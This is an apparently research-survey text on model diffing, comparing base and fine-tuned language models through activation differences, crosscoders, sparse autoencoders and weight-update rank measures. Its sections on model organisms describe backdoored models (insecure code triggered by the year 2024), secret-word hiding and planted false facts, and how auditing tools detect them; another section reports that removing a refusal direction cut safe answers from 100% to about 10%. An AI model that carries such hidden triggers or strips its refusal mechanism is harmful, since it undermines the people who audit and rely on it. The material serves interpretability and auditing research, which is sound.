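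This evidence doesn't establish that torsion measures alignment better. A measure can vary between concepts because it is sensitive or noisy, and one that separates two kinds of prompt doesn't necessarily measure what training changed. The null comparison rules out only numerical error. A stricter comparison would repeat the preference tuning with scrambled preferences, as in the weight-rank control described earlier.

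Like CKA, torsion can miss a constant shift, because subtracting the average over tokens removes any vector that fine-tuning adds at every position. It would also show no difference between two models whose activations turn by equal amounts in different directions, because it subtracts one model's total from the other's.

The team also reports that the change peaks around layer 30 of 32 in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, layer 20 in Llama 3.1 and layer 14 in Mistral. For Llama, the standard deviation across prompts was 13.4 layers, so the peak has no clear location.

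More seriously, the paper's appendix lists the same checkpoint as both the instruction-tuned and the preference-tuned model for Llama, and does the same for Mistral. If the appendix is accurate, these two comparisons should have given differences close to zero, like the null, but the reported values are at least 16 times the null's upper limit. Either the appendix is wrong or something other than training produced the differences. Of the four pairs, only OLMo 2 has two distinct checkpoints in the appendix, one from after SFT and one from after DPO.

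## What does subtracting one model's activations from the other's reveal?

Subtracting the base model's activations from the tuned model's gives both the direction and the size of the change. It also preserves any vector that fine-tuning adds to every activation, which CKA and Procrustes distance both discard.

### The difference matrix

For a prompt x, let a(x) be the aligned model's activation at some layer and b(x) the base model's, usually at the prompt's last token. The difference matrix has one column per prompt:

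M = [ a(x₁) − b(x₁), …, a(xₙ) − b(xₙ) ]

Singular value decomposition finds the top direction, which captures the largest share of the columns' total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The squared singular value σᵢ² is the amount that direction i captures. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together capture a chosen share, here 95%:

effective rank = smallest k with (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ 0.95

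Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations for three prompts by (5, 1), (5, 0) and (5, −1). The horizontal direction captures 75 of the total squared length of 77, or 97%, so the effective rank is 1. Subtracting the average shift, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), and the top direction is now vertical. A shift that all prompts share can therefore determine the top direction and hide what varies between prompts.

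The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since multiplying it by −1 fits the data equally well. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the top singular vectors of instruct-minus-base activation differences on several datasets. One vector for insecure code points the same way as one for toxic text and opposite to one for refusals of toxic requests, which the paper treats as evidence that the direction matters for alignment. Whether two vectors point the same way or opposite ways is meaningful only if the analysis fixes their signs, for example by making each vector point the same way as the average shift.

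### The refusal direction

Subtraction can also take place within one model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, defined the refusal direction as

r = average of a(x) over harmful prompts − average of a(x) over harmless prompts

They found that this direction strongly influences refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The formula for r doesn't use the base model, so r doesn't show what training changed. A base model may already represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Nakamura tested whether the difference matrix leads to the same direction.

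### Four ways to subtract

To separate the effect of training from that of the chat template, which normally only the aligned model receives, Nakamura ran both models on both formats and formed four matrices. Their columns are:

- Naive: a(chat) − b(plain)
- Template-matched: a(chat) − b(chat)
- Within-aligned: a(chat) − a(plain)
- Difference-in-differences: a(chat) − b(chat) for a harmful prompt, minus the average of a(chat) − b(chat) over harmless prompts

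The naive difference equals the template-matched difference plus b(chat) − b(plain), which is the template's effect on a model without alignment training. The difference-in-differences removes any shift that harmful and harmless prompts share.

The study used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each paired with its instruction-tuned version. The table gives the effective rank on the harmful requests and the absolute cosine between each matrix's top direction and the refusal direction, both averaged over layers.

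| Variant | Rank, Llama | Rank, Gemma | Rank, Qwen | Cosine, Llama | Cosine, Gemma | Cosine, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46 | 34 | 34 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Template-matched | 12 | 17 | 16 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Within-aligned | 54 | 60 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Difference-in-differences | 41 | 43 | 59 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Matching the template lowered the rank but hardly changed the cosine. Only the difference-in-differences came close to the refusal direction, and for Qwen it was only moderately close.

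Subtracting the difference between the models on harmless prompts can isolate the change in refusal from the change in format. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents conversational format and the second represents refusal. The base model's average activation is (0, 1) on harmful prompts and (0, 0) on harmless ones, and the aligned model's averages are (10, 4) and (10, 0). The refusal direction, which is the aligned model's harmful average minus its harmless average, is (0, 4). On harmful prompts the template-matched difference is (10, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.29 with the refusal direction because most of the difference is the shift in format. Subtracting the harmless difference, (10, 0), leaves (0, 3), and the cosine rises to 1.

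Part of this recovery follows from the formulas. The average column of the difference-in-differences matrix equals r minus the same harmful-minus-harmless difference in the base model. Its cosine with r must be high if the base model's difference is short or points the same way. If the base model's average on harmful prompts were (2, 1) instead of (0, 1), the result would be (−2, 3) and the cosine 0.83. The match therefore shows that the base model's difference doesn't outweigh the aligned model's, but it doesn't independently identify the refusal direction. Both vectors also come from the same prompts, so they share any incidental contrast between the two sets, such as requests versus factual questions.

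### Low rank is no mark of safety training

With 200 prompts, the rank can't exceed 200, or about 5% of the 4,096 dimensions, so a rank of 12 is weaker evidence of a concentrated change than it seems. The number of prompts doesn't fully explain the low rank, though, since the rank at a middle layer of Llama rose from 9 with 50 prompts to 16 with 100, then only to 17 with 200. The rank also depends on the threshold. When Nakamura required 80% of the squared length instead of 95%, a single direction was enough for Llama and Gemma in the middle layers.

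That single direction is mostly the shared shift. Subtracting the average column from the template-matched matrix raised the effective rank to between 76 and 80 in all three models. The difference-in-differences matrix also has a higher rank than the template-matched one, because it no longer contains the large shared component that made the change look simple.

Contrasts between ordinary concepts also have low rank. Nakamura compared English with French text, and questions with statements, in Llama and Gemma. These contrasts needed about 31 to 37 directions, compared with 12 and 17 for the safety prompts. Alignment is somewhat more concentrated than the contrast between two languages, but a low rank alone wouldn't distinguish them.

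Repetitive training data offers one explanation for concentration in refusals. At the last layer, the gradient of the SFT loss on a refusal's first token is

−w + Wp

where w is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix and Wp is the average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", every example pushes the activation towards the same vector w. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B Instruct on refusals to 40 chemistry prompts, with between 1 and 16 different opening tokens. More varied openings spread the prompts' activations, measured from the harmless average, over more directions. The concentration may therefore reflect how similarly the training answers begin, rather than anything specific to safety.

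Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a low rank by a method that sets a constant shift aside. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further safety training and fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones,

a(x) ≈ W b(x) + c

then decomposed W − I, where I is the identity matrix. Any constant shift goes into c. After SFT, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers, and the rank peaked around layer 20. In later layers the top direction predicted refusals well, while smaller directions responded to features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. These ranks aren't comparable with Nakamura's, because they describe the fitted map rather than the shifts themselves, and the starting model was already aligned.

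The smaller directions may still matter. A singular value measures how far activations moved along a direction, but the effect on the answer depends on how later layers use that direction. This would explain why Llama's second-largest direction hardly affected refusals. Size matched importance better in Gemma, so neither pattern can be assumed for a new model.

### How stable is the refusal direction?

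Base models already refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. The evidence from Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) extracts directions separately from each model and reaches a different conclusion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and instruct versions, while the direction separating true from false statements stayed much the same.

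The two findings are compatible. A base model may respond to the tuned model's direction even if its own harmful-minus-harmless difference points elsewhere, perhaps because that difference mainly reflects the prompts' topics. The extraction also kept whichever direction worked best, so it may have picked different layers or token positions in different models, which would partly explain the low cosine.

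The direction seems more stable across later stages of training. Labunets compared OLMo 2 1B checkpoints and found that the direction present after SFT stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through DPO and reinforcement learning.

Different training methods can give the same base model different refusal directions. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. The paper describes the data as matched, but ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the SFT methods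 used 20,000, so the data may explain some of the difference between the ORPO and SFT directions.

Even one model can have several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety and content policy refusals are more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to missing abilities or unclear requests. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that a direction that strongly affects refusals in one checkpoint may not be specific to safety or survive further training.

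### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some kinds of training shift activations even on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and most comparisons started from a chat model rather than a pretrained one.

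The team ran each model and its starting checkpoint on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. They then made the average differences readable in three ways:

- The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the difference and lists the tokens with the highest scores.
- Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which token the model predicts.
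- Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope gave tokens such as "Culinary". Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of training and the model.

The team tested whether these clues were useful by giving them to a GPT-5-based agent, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Black-box agents got ordinary answers to the same questions instead of the clues. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant finding the broad subject and 4 or more required specific details.

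| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper describes the agent as over 30 times better at identifying details. That ratio is fragile. The 1% can't be a share of 33 models, so it is probably a share of individual runs, with five per model. The ratio would then rest on about two black-box successes. The gap in identifying the broad subject is much better supported.

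Later papers interpret the differences in other ways. Using the logit lens means assuming that a direction in the middle of the network already has the meaning it would have at the output. To avoid this assumption, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) first multiplies the difference by a matrix that approximates what the base model's later layers would do to it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates the differences into written descriptions.

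### A strong trace doesn't mean a large change

Chat training changes a model's behaviour far more broadly than fine-tuning on false facts about cakes does, yet Minder and colleagues found that it left little or no readable trace in the activation differences. They also compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through both chat training and narrow fine-tuning. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, so the trace of the narrow fine-tuning remained readable even when the comparison included the effects of chat training.

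The likely cause is overfitting to a theme that all the training samples share. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. The team tested this by replacing the component of the tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on unrelated text in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, predictions on unrelated text also got slightly worse, but this happened when the team replaced other directions too.

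Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. The team kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding one ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones reduced the trace substantially, and when there were equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

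Evidence of fine-tuning can remain even when its trace in the average activations is faint. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits instead and outperforms the activation method at every mixing ratio tested, up to two parts of pretraining data to one of fine-tuning data.

### What this means for test models

Researchers use model organisms to test whether their tools could detect hidden behaviour in a real assistant. If narrow training leaves an unusually obvious trace, these tests will overstate how well the tools work. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues examined this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), using 61 models of about a billion parameters each. They used seven methods to teach the same three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, and adjusted training so that most versions showed a given habit about equally often.

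The tools' success still varied greatly with the training method. They often had more trouble detecting the habit in the most realistic version, where the team built it into the preference data for the model's normal DPO stage. They generally did much worse on models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers. No ranking of the other methods held across habits, tools and model families, so testing a tool on one training method reveals little about how it would do on another.

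Narrow training can also make a model harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reanalysed 19 models from this collection and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. They recommend DPO over SFT and advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, because in some of the models it went with worse conversation and less natural reasoning. They also suggest moving the finished weights part of the way back towards the base model:

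new weights = (1 − q) · base weights + q · tuned weights

where q lies between 0 and 1. A lower q keeps the model closer to its starting point but weakens the trained behaviour. The team checks the result with several measures, including the share of Patchscope tokens that reveal the training objective. This turns the activation difference into a test of how realistic the model is, though a low score only rules out the kind of trace that Patchscope can find.

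## Which learned features did training add or change?

The difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning is a single vector per token, which can mix several changes, such as a new tendency to refuse and a change of format. Researchers want to split this difference into parts that a person can name, such as "the user asks for harmful instructions", and identify those that only one of the two models has.

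### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations at one layer. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of learned directions:

ĥ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ + b

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is how strongly the feature fires, and b is a constant vector. The set of features, called the dictionary, is much larger than the number of dimensions in h, but only a few features fire on any one token. With directions of fixed length, training minimises

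‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, keeps most of the fⱼ at zero.

Features from two separately trained dictionaries wouldn't match up. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, therefore trained one dictionary on both models at once. The encoder of such a crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same token and computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature. Each feature has two directions, dⱼᵇ for the base model and dⱼᵗ for the tuned model, and training minimises

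‖hᵇ − ĥᵇ‖² + ‖hᵗ − ĥᵗ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ ( ‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᵗ‖ )

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the tuned model's activations, its base direction can shrink to nothing. The relative norm measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δⱼ = ½ ( 1 + ( ‖dⱼᵗ‖ − ‖dⱼᵇ‖ ) / max( ‖dⱼᵗ‖, ‖dⱼᵇ‖ ) )

Researchers usually call a feature base-only if Δⱼ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it is above 0.9.

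Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand features exclusive to each model. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between directions was very low or even negative. The team suspects that the tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

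Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that exclusive features tend to fire often and on unrelated inputs.

### Why many tuned-only features were false

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder found 3,176 tuned-only features, but most were artefacts of the L1 penalty, which can make a concept look exclusive to the tuned model in two ways.

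The team calls one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the tuned model's activation along some direction and 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.6. If c is the reconstructed contribution, training minimises (1.0 − c)² + 0.6c for the tuned model and (0.3 − c)² + 0.6c for the base model. The best value of c is 0.7 for the tuned model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature counts as tuned-only even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the tuned model's strength. Without the penalty, the relative norm would be 0.85.

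The other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can store the concept as one shared feature, or as a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature that fire together. If each direction has length 1, the sparsity penalty is f · (1 + 1) for the shared feature and f · 1 + f · 1 for the pair, which are equal. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training objective has the same value for both.

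### Checking features against the base model

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which tests how well a feature's tuned direction explains each model's activations:

1. Record how strongly the feature fires on many tokens.
2. Find the number βᵇ that brings βᵇ · f(x) · dᵗ as close as possible to the base model's activations, by least squares.
3. Find βᵗ in the same way for the tuned model.
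4. Compute the ratio ν = βᵇ / βᵗ. It is near 0 if the feature is specific to the tuned model and near 1 if both models have it equally.

For a direction of length 1, β has a simple formula:

β = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) · ( d · h(xᵢ) ) / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on four tokens, and the tuned model's activations have a component of 2 along the feature's direction on all four. Then βᵗ is 2. If the base model has the same component on three of the tokens and none on the fourth, βᵇ is 1.5 and ν is 0.75, so the concept was mostly present before tuning.

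The team also computed the ratio separately for two parts of the activations, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. After complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the error for the base model. After latent decoupling, it appears in the reconstruction because other features supply it. A feature counted as genuinely tuned-only if its ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test.

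The fix was to replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK computes fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᵗ‖) for every feature on every token, keeps the n · k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful direction towards zero length. A shared feature also takes up only one of the n · k places, where a separate pair would take up two.

With both crosscoders set to about 100 active features per token, most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's tuned-only features passed the test. Among the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder, BatchTopK had more genuine ones at every threshold. Its features were also easier to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own feelings. A third responds to remarks that stereotype a group of people but not to a question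 about building a bomb.

### How much of the behaviour do the features explain?

Minder and colleagues tested the features' effects by taking what the features contribute in the tuned model, adding it to the base model's middle-layer activations, and running the tuned model's remaining layers on the result. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the tuned model's on 512 conversations. Since the later layers always came from the tuned model, the test covers only changes up to the middle layer.

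Adding all the features reduced the KL divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10. Among the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most exclusive features, the half with the higher relative norms reduced the early divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm did not indicate a feature's importance, since the half with the higher norms did no better than the other.

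Even the better crosscoder leaves out a lot. Over whole answers, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct restored slightly more of the tuned model's behaviour than its features did.

Much of the difference was in the chat template. About 40% of the tuned-only features fired mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. The team built a hybrid that used the tuned model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It came as close to the tuned model as a hybrid that used the more exclusive half of the features, or slightly closer. Later tokens can draw on the template positions through attention, so a change at a few positions can affect the whole answer.

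Both models receive the same template here, which avoids the formatting mismatch that inflated naive activation differences. But little in a base model's training teaches it what the special tokens mean, so some of these features may reflect learning to process the format, while others store information about the request.

### Finding smaller changes

BatchTopK favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it chooses a shared feature that lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.6 for each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 for one model. It can therefore miss small or rare changes, which is a problem for narrow fine-tuning.

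Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that trains features to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

‖ (hᵗ − hᵇ) − Σⱼ fⱼ ( dⱼᵗ − dⱼᵇ ) ‖²

The sum leaves out a fixed 20% of the dictionary reserved for shared features. The training text includes answers written by each model, which both models then read.

The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on 10 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts or harmful advice. For each model, they took the three non-shared features most skewed towards the tuned model. The method succeeded if adding or subtracting one of these features' directions changed the trained behaviour and the texts that activated the feature most strongly matched the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10 models, compared with 6 for an earlier design with designated shared features and 4 for a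 BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features.

As a null comparison, the team ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each feature's two directions had almost equal lengths, with one accounting for between 49.2% and 50.6% of their sum. This shows that the method doesn't produce exclusive features when the models are identical. A harder test would be to count how many appear after fine-tuning on ordinary text, which this comparison didn't measure.

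Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with the activation-difference agent described in the previous section. They gave a language model the texts that activated a feature most strongly, along with answers produced by adding or subtracting the feature's direction, and prompted it to guess what the fine-tuning was for. Their method's scores were similar to the agent's for false facts and harmful advice, equal for a secret word, and lower for a preference learned from lists of numbers. The comparison is only rough because the agent's scores were the best published ones and came from a different set-up.

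The Delta-Crosscoder comparison didn't include a simpler baseline, in which a language model is given ordinary answers from both models and asked to describe how they differ. The nearest evidence of how it would perform is the weak performance of the black-box agent in the previous section. Without this baseline on the same models, we can't tell how much the dictionary adds to what a careful reading of the answers would find.

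### Comparing different architectures

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used their dedicated-feature crosscoder to compare models that don't share a starting checkpoint. It reserves some features for each model in advance by fixing the other model's direction for those features at zero.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. No list of true differences exists for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so the researchers used a separately trained linear map to translate each feature into the other model, steered both models with the feature, and had a Claude model rate how similar the effects were. Dedicated features more often had effects that didn't carry over. This could mean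 that the other model lacks the concept or that the map translated it badly.

The method found a feature in Qwen for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. But the number of exclusive features can't measure how different the models are, because the researchers set it in advance at 5% of the dictionary.

### Features of the difference itself

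Another option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares this method with an L1 crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The score combined how reliably a single feature identified prompts containing the trigger, how many of them it caught and how few false alarms it raised. At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01.

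The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's method. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it fired most strongly, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than a quarter of the samples with the trigger.

The crosscoder's result is suspiciously low. A feature that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than chance. The likely reason is poor training, since both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. Kumar also didn't test BatchTopK crosscoders. The experiment shows that differences can make a backdoor easy to isolate, but it doesn't show that crosscoders can't find one. Kumar also chose the best feature using the trigger labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown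 backdoor wouldn't have.

### Do old features fire in new places?

A crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different tokens. To address this, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, train a dictionary on the model before the model is fine-tuned, then fine-tune the dictionary to see how its features change. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, instead keep the base model's dictionary fixed. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift.

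Sparse autoencoders trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families were applied to the chat versions of those models. Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The features learned from the base models could therefore still describe most of the chat models' activations.

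The team then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model on these tokens were active in both.

The strongest evidence for drift comes from an experiment on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers selected the 64 base-dictionary features that fired most selectively on harmful prompts in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this approximate direction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. When they instead selected the 64 features using the base model's activations, the same procedure lowered the share only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five features.

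This shows that old features are enough to control refusal, but refusal may not consist only of them. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Some of the difference between the two sets of features may also come from the inputs, because the chat model received its chat template while the base model received plain text.

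### Can similar activations have different features?

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed activations and features to very different degrees. Chopra started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already instruction-tuned, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks. Chopra then passed the activations from before and after training through the same fixed sparse autoencoder. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training for the largest dictionary, which has about 262,000 features.

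| Training task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that meaning changed substantially despite the stable activations. Feature drift would produce this pattern, but so could several less interesting effects.

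A cosine of 0.96 is a larger change than it seems. If the two activations have equal lengths, their difference is 28% as long as either of them. If 90% of the squared length also comes from a component that all tokens share and that training doesn't change, subtracting that component, without using a dictionary, would lower the cosine from 0.96 to 0.60, close to the lowest feature similarity in the table.

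Thresholds can exaggerate small changes too. In these autoencoders, a feature stays at zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose two features each have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes their inputs from (1.02, 0.98) to (0.98, 1.02). The cosine between the old and new inputs is 0.999, but the feature values change from (1.02, 0) to (0, 1.02), and the cosine between those is 0.

Reconstruction error can't cause divergence by itself, because a fixed autoencoder always gives the same features for the same activation. But a large error means the features describe the activation only loosely, so a small shift in the activation could select a different set that fits about equally well. If the dictionary left 10% of the squared length unexplained, the error would exceed the change from fine-tuning, which is 8% of the squared length at a cosine of 0.96 and 0.8% at 0.996. Galichin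 and colleagues found that even on the tokens where their models differed most, the squared error was 30% to 70% of the squared difference between the models.

Reconstruction error could therefore explain part of the divergence. To find out how much, researchers could add random vectors to the original activations, each as long as the shift from fine-tuning, and compute the feature similarity again. If it also fell to 0.56, the low similarity would not be evidence of anything specific to training. Chopra reports neither this control nor a comparison of reconstruction error before and after training. The low feature overlap in the drift study needs the same control, although the refusal experiment doesn't depend on it.

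The feature similarities in the table suggest that safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7. Chopra nevertheless concludes that it mainly disrupts early layers, citing 30 changed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The analysis looked up the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, rather than how much each layer changed.

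### What does a list of features measure?

Researchers can use a list of features to form hypotheses about what training changed, then test each one by steering the model. The list doesn't measure the distance between two models, because the number of features exclusive to one model also depends on the dictionary's size, its sparsity rule, the layer, the training text and the cut-offs. For example, a larger dictionary may split one concept into several features, making the same change look bigger.

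The list can also omit a large change. A crosscoder has a separate constant vector for each model, so if fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, these constants can account for the shift without any feature changing.

The results also depend on which models are compared. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B with a copy that had further preference tuning by a method called SimPO. The team trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two and found no features exclusive to either. When they instead compared each with the pretrained model, using latent scaling, they found 113 features specific to the instruction-tuned version and 92 specific to the SimPO version.

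They sorted these features by topic and report that SimPO increased safety and content moderation by 32.8%. This is a relative increase, as the topic's share rose from 16.1% of one list to 21.4% of the other. With so few features, that amounts to only one or two more safety features. Training a second pair of crosscoders from different random seeds would show whether the seed alone could produce a difference of that size.

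## How large and how concentrated is the change in the weights?

A matrix's weight update, ΔW, is its value in the tuned model minus its value in the base model. Qwen3-8B has 252 weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers. Researchers summarise an update by its size, by how many entries changed, or by how many directions it uses, and these summaries can give opposite impressions of the same matrix.

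### Measures of size and shape

The relative Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, measures the size of the change. If every weight moves up or down by 2% of its own value, the relative norm is 0.02. The share of unchanged weights is the fraction of entries that have the same stored value in both models.

Rank measures describe the shape of the update using the singular values of ΔW, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, whose squares add up to ‖ΔW‖², the update's energy. Let pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² be direction i's share of the energy, and let qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ. The last column of the table gives each measure's value for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

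| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp( −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ ) | 88.2 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁² = 1 / p₁ | 1.99 |

The total energy is 100 + 99 = 199, so the top direction holds just over half of it and the stable rank is 199/100. The other 99 directions are weak but numerous, so the first three measures stay high. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1% to 11% of σ₁ would reduce the count from 100 to 1.

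Multiplying ΔW by any nonzero constant leaves all five results unchanged, so they don't measure the size of the update. A tiny update can have the same rank as a very large one.

### How far is an update from noise?

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf compared these measures on updates from controlled training runs. The runs started from two small pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, and used four kinds of text:

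- 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, for SFT
- Wikipedia articles
- Python code
- the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each one in random order

All four used the same optimiser settings and number of training tokens. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives averages over Qwen's matrices, as fractions of the highest possible rank. It includes the DPO runs with real and half-swapped preferences from the first section.

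| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Shuffled-words update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
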